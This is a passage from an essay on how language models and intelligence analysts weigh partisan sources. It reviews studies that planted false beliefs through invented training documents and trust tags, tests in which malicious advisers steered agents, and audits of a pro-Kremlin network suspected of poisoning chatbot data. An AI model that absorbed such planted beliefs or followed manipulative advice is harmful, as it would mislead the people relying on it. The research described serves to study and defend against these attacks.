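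When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias was, it did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit the account well, and the researchers cannot explain it.

A bigger limitation is that "reliable" here meant only that a source agreed with the rest of the training data. A model trained on the world's newspapers in early 2003 would probably have read far more text that agreed with Washington about Iraq's weapons than text that agreed with Naji Sabri, the Iraqi foreign minister who correctly denied them, so it would have learned to discount Sabri. The researchers warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could make bad sources look consistent. They used only toy data, and they say an important next step is to test on the kind of text that real models learn from.

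Later work gives little sign that models apply such lessons to ordinary marks of credibility. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to mention real, well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all. This made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claim. Whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another mattered much more. But all the documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. A better test would train a model on 20,000 documents from a respected institute and 20,000 from an exile newspaper that contradicted them.

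Training can also deliberately make a model trust one source completely, but the model may then become less alert to falsehood in general. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept statements inside a special tag. The trained models held to a tagged false statement in 47 to 55 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. An internal signal that normally marks falsehoods almost disappeared for tagged statements, and it was about four-fifths weaker for false statements outside the tag.

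### A record of past answers

Researchers can show a model what each source said before, rather than leave the source's reputation implicit in the training data. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Context Learning*, where the sources were "peers", other language models whose answers a model sees before giving its own.

The first experiment measured what ordinary reinforcement learning teaches. Small models saw five earlier questions and a new one, each with two peers' answers, and earned a reward for answering the new one correctly. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, so the models could have scored 100 per cent by identifying the reliable peer and copying its answer. After training on mathematics and programming problems, they scored between 43 and 76 per cent when they saw only the peers' answers, and between 84 and 87 per cent when they also saw the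 peers' reasoning.

To find out whether the models had used the record at all, the researchers swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model that relied on the record would have done very poorly. In another test, both peers were wrong. The table shows accuracy when the models saw the peers' reasoning.

| Model and task | Normal | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong | Trained with no peers |
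|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, programming | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, programming | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% | 43.2% |

Swapping the roles made little difference, so the models must have been choosing whichever answer looked more convincing. That can be sensible, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but the models were not checking the proofs very well. When both peers were wrong, they did worse than models that had trained without peers, and when they saw only the peers' answers, their accuracy fell to between 5 and 14 per cent.

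The remedy is to make the model judge the peers before it sees the new question, much as NATO officers are supposed to grade a source separately from its report. The model first reads only the history and names the most reliable peer. It then gets that judgment, the new question and the new answers. Even without training, this raised Qwen's score on programming from 50 to 76 per cent when it saw only the peers' answers. Training that also rewarded the model for naming the right peer raised the score to 89 per cent, or 100 per cent when it saw the peers' reasoning.

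The steps had to be separate. When the researchers gave the same extra reward in a single step, the trained model scored 55 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when trained without the extra reward. It had learned to use the new answers, rather than the record, to guess which peer was reliable.

Larger models benefited too, but using the record made them vulnerable. In a harder version, one truthful peer faced three that argued for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6 per cent on a set of general questions alone and 97.8 per cent with the two-step method. When the trusted peer started giving wrong answers, its score fell to 66.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues rightly present this fall as confirmation that the model uses the record, but it is also the harm that a double agent does. On these figures, using the record beats answering alone only if the trusted peer misleads the model less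 than about two times in five. On a set of hard science questions, where the score fell from 97.5 to 35 per cent, the limit is about one time in eight. These limits are rough because the sets had only 90 and 40 questions. GPT-5-mini's score fell much less, from 87.8 to 78.9 per cent on the general questions, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answers against its own knowledge.

The histories also left out the correct answers, so the model had to judge each peer's answers itself. On the science questions, two small Qwen models identified the reliable peer only 40 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model that judges sources by its own beliefs will come to trust sources that share its mistakes, as the theory section explained. An analyst who logs which sites inspectors confirmed can avoid this problem by giving the model those results.

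### Reliability labels

Many fact-checking systems give the model a label for each source but no track record. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) introduces TrustSwap, a test of how models use such labels. A model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a source and a label such as HIGH or LOW trust. It gives a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence from 0 to 1, and a decision on whether to search for more evidence. The test then swaps the HIGH and LOW labels and leaves the evidence unchanged. Under the paper's rule, the swap is allowed to change the model's confidence and its decision about searching, but never its verdict.

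Confidence and the search decision each moved in the right direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. Verdicts also changed, and the table shows how often they did in the main test for an 8-billion-parameter model. It counts only pairs in which the model was at least 70 per cent confident of one of its two verdicts.

| Qwen3-8B | All changes | Between supported and refuted | To or from "not enough information" |
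|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| After training with the remedy | 14.7% | 3.0% | 11.7% |

The reward did not use the source labels, yet training made the model's verdicts depend on them more in all six combinations of data and prompt. The training data may have encouraged this, since the correct verdict was "refuted" for every training claim that came with a LOW source. But reversals of verdict became rarer, and they should have become more common if the model had learned that LOW means false. The increased dependence on labels came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information", which are easier to defend.

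The remedy, trust-swap augmentation, trains the model on each claim twice, once with the labels exchanged, and rewards it for giving the same verdict both times. In a model of 4 billion parameters, it cut verdict changes from 8.9 to 7.8 per cent in the main test and had a clear effect in four of the six settings, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from fewer switches to "not enough information", and reversals did not fall. The researchers detected no effect at 8 billion parameters. They had to train the larger model with steps a quarter of the size, which may have made the training too weak, but they haven't tested this explanation. Writing the rule into the prompt more than doubled the smaller model's verdict changes, to 20 per cent, mostly because the prompt also advised the model to hold back when it had only LOW sources.

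### Should a label be able to change the verdict?

On a Bayesian view, the rule can't hold in general, because how much weight testimony deserves depends on who gives it. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is based on this principle.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds. A HIGH source supports it with a likelihood ratio of 9, and a LOW source denies it with a ratio of 1.5. The odds in favour are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. Swapping the labels lowers the probability to 0.14, so a model that still answered "supported" would be wrong.

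Su and colleagues point out that about three-quarters of the smaller trained model's reversals happened in sets of evidence with no LOW source. In these sets the exchange demoted all the HIGH sources together, and they argue that no way of weighing the evidence could explain a reversal. But the sets could also contain MEDIUM or UNKNOWN sources, whose labels the exchange didn't change. If one of those disagreed with a HIGH source, demoting the HIGH source could rightly change the verdict. Prior knowledge can also justify a reversal. If a claim starts at a probability of 0.10 and a HIGH source supports it with a likelihood ratio of 30, its probability rises to 0.77, and the natural verdict is "supported". If demotion lowers the ratio to 1.5, the probability rises only to 0.14, and the natural verdict is "refuted".

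One of the researchers' own examples supports letting the verdict change. The claim is that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence is two figures from the agency's own website. When the website's label changed from HIGH to LOW, the smaller model switched from "supported" to "not enough information". Under the rule, this is an error. But the agency has a stake in looking effective, and a reader who has just learned that its figures are unreliable has good reason to withhold judgment.

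The rule is reasonable if "verdict" means what the evidence supports when taken at face value and "confidence" means how far to believe it. An analyst makes the same distinction when she writes that the exiles report a weapons site and adds her own estimate of 0.39. The rule is also a good defence against tampering, since someone who can alter labels should not be able to dictate verdicts. And if raters have marked an exile group LOW mainly because they dislike it, the rule limits the damage. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible and report reversals separately for readers who prefer a weaker one.

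Credibility-aware generation, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the opposite approach by giving the model a reliability score with each retrieved text, so that unreliable text affects the answer less. Deng and colleagues (2025) seek a similar effect by modifying the model's attention, the internal mechanism that sets how much each passage contributes. Weighting texts this way is closer to Bayes' rule, but a single score, like an Admiralty grade, doesn't show which way a source is biased, so the exiles' accusation and their denial would get the same discount. A more useful label would give the exiles' two accusation rates.

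### How claims turned out

An analyst mostly wants to know whether a source's claims come true, and developers have begun to train models on forecasting questions that have since resolved. The model reads what was available at the time, gives a probability, and earns a reward that depends on what happened. A common choice is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency *q* and the model answers *p*, its average penalty is

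*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For the tractor factory, the best answers are 0.39 after an accusation and 0.10 after a denial. In principle, a model could learn both numbers from outcomes, without a reliability label or a description of the group's politics.

Rewarding correct yes-or-no answers would train the model to ignore the exiles here. Both probabilities are below one half, so the best answer would be "no" whatever the exiles said. Su and colleagues' reward had this weakness because it scored the verdict and not the confidence.

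Even with the Brier score, the training signal is weak. At the rates assumed for the exiles, a model that ignores them and always answers 0.30 has an average penalty of 0.210, while a model that weighs them perfectly has one of 0.191. Scores vary so much by chance from claim to claim that it would take about 120 resolved claims for this advantage to reach two standard errors, a usual threshold for ruling out chance, and the exile group has made only ten. The model would have to learn from many partisan groups at once and generalize from what they have in common.

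Nobody seems to have tested whether models trained on resolved forecasts learn to discount biased sources. The nearest evidence, Zhou and colleagues' experiment, is discouraging because small models trained with ordinary rewards did not learn to use a source's record even when it was perfect. Learning from forecasts would be harder, because no source is always right about them. The developer also has to decide who settles each question. If the training set takes its answers from official statements, the model will learn to treat governments as always right.

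### Judging the advice without outcomes

When outcomes are scarce, a system can have the model evaluate each piece of advice on its merits. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that repaired a security flaw. A separate model advised them at each step, either helpfully or maliciously.

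The agents could tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave helpful advice an average of 0.54 and malicious advice −0.47. But when the researchers didn't ask for a rating, bad advice still did a great deal of harm. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models naively trusting because it rewards them for satisfying requests, though they did not test this.

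Their main remedy, a "vigilance harness", works while the model is running and involves no training. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. Another rates that action with the adviser's arguments left out, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The system uses the rating to update its trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5. If the adviser's action differs from the one chosen without advice, the system takes the adviser's only when this trust exceeds the agent's usual success rate. The researchers compared the harness with a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. The success rates below are approximate, calculated from the average changes they report. Without an adviser, the agents succeeded about 71 per cent of the time.

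| Safeguard | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the agents did about as well as they would have with no adviser, whether the advice was good or bad. This follows from the formula, which sets trust at 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after one recommendation with a positive rating *v*. In a task with a single decision, an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time alone would change its mind only for advice it rated at about 0.9 or higher. The harness therefore protects well against saboteurs but makes poor use of a partisan who knows something the agent does not.

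### Copying ratings or learning from results

A developer who wants a model to judge partisan sources can train it on published ratings or on outcomes. Ratings are easy to get and cover many outlets, but a model that learns to match them also learns the raters' mistakes, including any political lean. In TrustSwap, the labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, from a hand-made list of about 150 websites, and from rules about the endings of web addresses. A model trained on such labels could perfectly predict how the raters would judge an exile group without learning how often the group is right.

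Judging sources by outcomes avoids this problem but works only for claims that resolve, so the best approach is probably to start from the rating and revise it as outcomes come in. Suppose a rating implies that a group is right 40 per cent of the time, and the developer gives it the weight of ten checked claims. If the group then gets eight out of ten claims right, the estimate rises to 60 per cent (12 out of 20). If it instead gets 80 out of 100 right, the estimate rises to 76 per cent, and the rating has little effect.

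Outsiders can't read the training data of a model already in use to find out whether it inherited its trust in sources from their reputations or calibrated that trust to their records. The developers of the models that Khan and colleagues tested had not released that data, so the researchers had to search public collections of text instead. Only a test in which a source's record doesn't match its reputation can distinguish the two kinds of trust.

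An invented country would be a good setting because its inventors would know the truth about every claim. One exile group's workforce figures could always be 50 per cent too high, while another's could be just as far off on average but sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The model would see both groups' past figures beside the true ones, and then each group would report 2,000 workers at a new site. The researchers could make the following changes.

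| Change | A model that has learned how the sources err | A model that relies on reputation or a flat discount |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the exaggerating group with the erratic one | Stops subtracting a third and instead moves the figure towards what is normal for such sites | Gives the same answer for both |
| Give the exiles' record to the governing party, and the party's record to the exiles | Applies each correction to whoever now has that record | Keeps discounting the exiles |
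| Have the first group start doubling its figures halfway through | Soon answers about 1,000 | Keeps using the old discount |
| Move to a new subject, such as a minister's intentions | Carries over only part of what it has learned | Trusts or distrusts the source equally on everything |

When the record is short, a party's name can reasonably affect a model's answer a little, so researchers who swap the parties' names should use records of different lengths and check that the names matter less as the records grow. When a source changes its habits, a model that averages the whole record will adjust too slowly. After 20 figures that were 50 per cent too high and five that were 100 per cent too high, it would estimate an average exaggeration of 60 per cent and correct a claim of 2,000 to 1,250, when the true figure is 1,000. For new subjects, researchers can reuse the design of Guan's village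 experiment. Its claims about the causes of a fever had no right answer, though, so Guan could measure how far trust spread but not whether it should have. In an invented country, the researchers could decide in advance how closely accuracy on one subject goes with accuracy on another.

These experiments also need a standard for how much a model should trust a source. As Ravikiran and Vohra point out, this depends partly on the model's own confidence, so the test should record the probability it assigns to a claim before it is shown what the source says. The test should also mix true claims with false ones, to detect a model that discounts every source.

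Checking answers to direct questions would not be enough. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. Asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In a game that required acting on the same facts, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. A model might likewise state the right discount for the exiles and then recommend sanctions as if their claims needed no discount, or the reverse. Wording can also be biased even when the numbers are correct. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, and the models repeated the claim about arrests even when the posts gave the uninflated figure of 24.

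The most informative experiment would compare three copies of one model, with one trained on ratings, one on outcomes, and one on neither. The researchers would test all three on sources absent from training and give those sources new names. If the copy trained on outcomes did no better than the untrained one, it would have learned which sources to distrust but not how to judge new ones.

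## Language models in intelligence work and on a contested web

Intelligence agencies have begun using language models without waiting for tests like these. Most of what outsiders know about this use comes from officials' speeches, often to contractors. The speakers have good reason to make their agencies sound up to date, so it matters whether they are describing work already done or work they hope to do.

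### What agencies are known to do

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by an American and an Australian think tank, described both countries' intelligence agencies as cautious about generative AI. Managers of analysts had banned it or severely limited its use because the systems made mistakes, the rules were unclear, and some doubted that a model could add much to a trained expert's work.

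The best-documented current use is a CIA system called OSIRIS. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, it uses language models to summarise large amounts of open-source material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. Exile groups make most of their announcements in public, so partisan claims are most likely to reach a model through open-source material.

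In an April 2026 speech, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human was involved. If an officer chose the sources or checked the draft, they could have noticed any claim that came from exiles. Defense One's article on the speech doesn't identify who checked the report or what it was based on.

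Most of the rest is plans and research. The National Security Agency (NSA) wants AI to help analysts sift its data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency also planned to start a reorganisation in October that would include a centre for AI (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). In 2023, the intelligence agencies' research arm launched a programme called REASON to point analysts to evidence they have missed and to compare competing explanations. *LLMs to Fill the Void* (gwaipa) cites REASON as an example of AI already used in analysis, but a research programme is weak evidence of daily use.

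| Task | Status, by public accounts |
|---|---|
| Summarising and searching open sources | In use at the CIA |
| Generating a whole intelligence report | Done at least once at the CIA |
| Drafting key judgments, editing, and comparing drafts with tradecraft standards | Planned at the CIA, within two years by Semafor's account |
| Sifting the NSA's data | Planned |
| Finding missed evidence and checking an analyst's reasoning | Research programme |
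| Teams of AI agents that officers manage | A CIA aim for the next decade |

The CIA is also buying technology faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), its director said the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, when a single one had often taken three years. He promised to take "smart risks" and said that only people can decide which path to follow. He didn't describe how analysts use language models. Unless testing speeds up too, faster buying leaves less time to find out how a model treats partisan sources before analysts rely on it.

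Almost everything else that bears on partisan sources is secret. Outsiders don't know which models analysts use for which tasks or what instructions those models get about sources. They can't tell how often a summary leaves out an exile group's name, or whether such an error has ever reached a president. They know even less about allied agencies. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was using AI by 2024 but doesn't say what for.

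### Speed, delegation and judgment

People inside the agencies disagree about how worried to be about language models, and some have debated the question in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers can't watch a foreign cabinet or a missile base themselves, so they delegate the watching and the interpreting. An analyst who has a model read her sources delegates part of that work again, so she needs to know how the model judges the exiles, just as her minister needs to know how she judges them.

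In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues that when the platforms analysts work on reward speed and easy reading, they gradually make restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely shows up as an immediate error. Source descriptions are easily lost on such platforms. "A weapons site operates under the factory" is quicker to read than a sentence explaining that the claim comes from exiles who have had four of their ten reported sites confirmed, so an editor or a model told to write clearly will tend to produce the shorter version.

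In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, sees more danger in going slowly and warns that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. For partisan sources, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because software can attach a source's full record to every claim much faster than an officer can type it, but someone has to ask for this feature when the agency buys the system.

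Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, worries in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts will give AI text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, especially when they are short of time. Pfaff adds that models may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, which can be wrong, as it was in early 2003 when the common view was that Iraq possessed banned weapons. The essay reports no experiment on analysts, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

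### One report's path through the workflow

Suppose the exile group posts its announcement about the tractor factory on its own website in the morning, and ten other sites have copied it by noon. The analyst's ministry has a system that searches, removes duplicates, summarises, drafts and checks. This system is hypothetical, but agencies already use language models for some of these tasks and plan to use them for others.

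A retrieval system fetches the passages that best match the analyst's question, so her wording affects what she gets. "What evidence is there of weapons work at the factory?" will mostly retrieve the accusation, while "What does the factory make?" may also retrieve passages about the tractors. Russo (2025), in *Keeping Ideology Out of Intelligence Analysis*, makes the general point that the framing of a problem influences which sources analysts consider credible. Retrieval systems also commonly cut long pages into pieces. If the group gives its name in the first paragraph and the location in the ninth, the model may receive the location without the name of the group that reported it.

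**Removing duplicates** keeps the analyst from counting one announcement many times. If she treated eleven copies as eleven independent accusations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her belief would rise from 0.30 to 0.97, when the single announcement justifies only 0.39. But the software has to keep one copy, and if it keeps the one from the best-known site, the exiles' claim will appear to come from a news agency. The software can also delete new information. Suppose the group posts a correction in the afternoon that repeats the morning's text except for one sentence, which now says that the factory makes only tractors. Software that looks for near-identical wording might delete the correction, which should have lowered her belief sharply.

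A language model summarizing an opposition group's claim might write, "Reports indicate that a weapons site employing 2,000 people operates beneath a tractor factory." This omits the group's name, its motive, and the fact that it usually exaggerates workforce figures by 50 per cent. Starting with "A controversial opposition group alleges" would preserve the motive, but a reader couldn't tell from "controversial" whether to discount the claim by a tenth or ignore it.

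A model drafts a key judgment from the summary, writing that the site "likely" exists. Under Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of at least 55 per cent. The site's probability is 39 per cent, so the judgment should say "unlikely", even though the accusation has made the site more probable than it was that morning.

Ellis expects AI to compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Such a checker could flag a missing source description, but it could also pass a draft just because it cites a source, describes it and uses an approved probability word. Neither the checker nor a human reviewer could tell that a cited news agency had only repeated an announcement by exiles unless they had the original announcement as well as the draft.

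To reconstruct the discount, a reviewer needs a record that stays with the claim from one step to the next:

| Step | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The analyst's question, the pages found, and the original announcement with its date |
| Removing duplicates | The copies that the software merged, and who made the claim first |
| Summary | The source's name, stake, grade and past errors, in separate fields that a rewrite can't delete |
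| Draft | The probability before the report, the two accusation rates, and the probability after it |
| Review | The model's version, its instructions, and the changes that people made |

The central entry for the tractor factory could be short: "An exile group made the claim on its own website. There are ten copies and no other source. The claim is rated D3. Four of the ten sites the group accused earlier were confirmed. It accuses an estimated 90% of guilty sites and 60% of innocent ones, so its claim raises the probability that the factory is guilty from 0.30 to 0.39. The group gave the workforce as 2,000, which we corrected to about 1,300."

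The final probability alone would be nearly useless to the reviewer. An analyst could reach 0.39 by starting at 0.30 and giving the accusation a likelihood ratio of 1.5, by starting at 0.39 and ignoring the exiles, or by starting at 0.14 and treating the accusation as four times as likely if the site is real as if it is not. With the full entry, a reviewer who thinks the group accuses 80 per cent of innocent factories can put in that figure and get 0.33. The record would also help when a source turns out to be a fabricator, because the agency could find every assessment that relied on him. In 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not link its warning about the Iraqi exiles' Source Two to his report.

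Pfaff's proposals, which include marking what AI contributed, describing the prompts and keeping audit logs, would supply part of this record. A log of prompts would show a reviewer what the analyst asked, but not how much weight the source received. Russo suggests a reasoning log with two columns, one for evidence and its uncertainties and one for value judgments. "Inspectors confirmed four of ten sites" belongs in the first and "the group is extremist" in the second. If a discount rests only on the second column, it reflects prejudice or at least lacks recorded evidence.

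The main drawback of a full record is that it might expose an informant. An agency could restrict access to the name and leave the error rates visible, although a very specific record can still identify a source. Keeping the record takes less time than it used to, because software can fill in the dates, copies and model version automatically.

Some reformers want to drop the separate steps of the intelligence cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) envisions collection, analysis and dissemination happening at the same time, and The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that speeding up the old sequence is not enough. A model might judge a claim better if it could consider source and content together. But if it gave only a final judgment, nobody could tell whether it had discounted the source for good reasons or guessed correctly by luck. A merged system would therefore need a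 record of how it weighed the claim even more than a system with separate steps would.

### Can anyone test the summaries?

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how to verify that model-written summaries meet Directive 203's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. They think the ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a topic is too powerful to ignore, but they point out that models can invent sources and give different answers to the same input, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this. The project has no method or results yet.

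Traceability is the easiest of the three standards to test. Researchers could have the model summarise reports whose origins they know, and count how many summaries still identify the first source. If a system loses the name 5 per cent of the time, 60 summaries would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one such failure. They should run each report several times because the model's answers vary. To test political independence, they could swap the names of the exiles and the government while keeping each side's record attached to its claims, and see whether the summary became more or less sceptical. These tests would not show whether the model's discount was the right size, which researchers could only judge using claims that somebody has since checked.

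### Pro-Russian websites in chatbots' answers

Outsiders can observe the problem in public chatbots, but not in secret systems. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in many languages. Few people visit the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the network might be targeting the software that gathers text for language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

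In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as somebody who wanted help spreading it. Of the 450 answers, about 33 per cent repeated the falsehood, 48 per cent debunked it and 18 per cent avoided the question. Fifty-six answers, or 12 per cent, linked to the network's articles.

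That August, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their audit of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that these "data voids" were the main cause, and found little evidence that anyone had successfully groomed the models.

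The two audits differ much more in how often chatbots repeated falsehoods (33 per cent against 5) than in how often they linked to the network's pages (12 per cent against 8). So the pages reached the chatbots at fairly similar rates, and the audits differ mainly in what the chatbots did with them. The prompts probably explain much of that difference, since two-thirds of NewsGuard's either assumed the falsehood or asked for help with it. In a third audit, published in October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots and found that wording mattered. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a quarter of their answers to malicious questions, but in little more than a tenth of their answers to neutral ones.

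NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies and gains if they worry about disinformation, so its choice of prompts deserves scrutiny. Its count is still useful because people do ask leading questions, and it helps show how models respond to them. For someone who asks neutrally about a well-reported event, the 5 per cent figure is the better guide.

An intelligence analyst belongs to neither group. She may ask neutral questions, but often about places that nobody else has written about. Suppose a search picks ten pages at random on a topic. If there are 200 independent pages and 20 from the network, about one of the ten will come from the network. If there are only two independent pages and the same 20 from the network, about nine will. The tractor factory is a data void of this kind on the day of the exiles' announcement, when a search may find only the announcement and its copies.

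The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the network has altered what models learn in training, developers need to filter their training data. If the falsehoods come from web searches, a chatbot can check who first made a claim and tell the user when it finds no independent source. Asking the same question with web search switched off would help to identify the cause. A falsehood that disappears probably came from the search, and one that remains was probably already in the model. All three audits tested chatbots from 2025, so their percentages may not apply to the models of late 2026.

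Blocking the network's sites would remove a lot of repetition and lose little information, since most of the material exists elsewhere. Blocking the Russian sources behind it would be a worse idea for an analyst, because she should want to see statements against interest, such as a pro-Kremlin channel conceding that Russia has lost a ship.

Language models also make it easier for a source to invent a story. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns officers who run human sources that fabricators may use AI. Curveball had studied chemical engineering, and analysts who couldn't meet him believed him partly because his account was technically plausible. With a good model, a fabricator can now produce plausible technical detail without that training. Such detail therefore deserves less weight than it did in 2002, and a source's record on claims that have been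 checked deserves more.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

Training affects how much weight a model gives each source, and the US government now uses its contracts to influence the developers who do that training. An order President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the documents that vendors must supply and on how users can report outputs that break the principles.

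The order allowed exceptions for national security systems. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), Trump then directed the national security agencies not to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias". As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum defines "steerability" and "robustness" but not "ideological bias".

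Supporters have a reasonable case, since taxpayers of every party pay for these systems and few would want a vendor's politics to influence an intelligence assessment unnoticed. The July 2025 order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Khan and colleagues' finding that most of the larger models they tested favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets is better evidence where partisan sources are concerned. The June memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That could stop a vendor's update from changing how an analyst's system treats exile groups without the agency knowing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the whole policy as a way to get the best AI to intelligence officers while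 ensuring that they use it responsibly.

Critics doubt that a government can be trusted to enforce neutrality. When the July order came out, Senator Edward Markey argued that it gave companies a financial incentive to avoid chatbot answers that would upset the administration. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads the June memorandum as an attempt to compel AI companies to comply with administration policies. The privacy group EPIC objects on different grounds, saying in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

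The missing definition matters most when a government has a favourite source. Suppose the minister wants sanctions and the model puts the chance of a weapons site at 0.39. Her officials could call that answer biased against the exiles, and a vendor afraid of losing its contract could adjust the model until it gave 0.60. Requiring a repeated pattern gives the vendor some protection, but not much if the officials who judge the pattern also wanted the higher number.

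A "neutral" model could give both parties' claims equal weight, or it could weight each party's claims by its record of accuracy, but it can't do both when the records differ. Suppose the exiles have been right about four claims in ten and the government they fled about eight in ten. Equal weighting ignores that difference, while weighting by record will look hostile to the exiles. Weighting by record is more useful to an analyst, and it is the kind of neutrality that people with opposing politics could check. They could swap the two records, leave the names alone, and see whether the weights change with the records. A contract could require a vendor to pass that test without either side having to agree on which party deserves to be believed.

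The June memorandum required a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard methods for testing such systems within 120, along with a classified annex. Outsiders can run the exchange on the public version of a model, but the memorandum lets agencies customise commercial models or build their own, and only people with clearances can test those.
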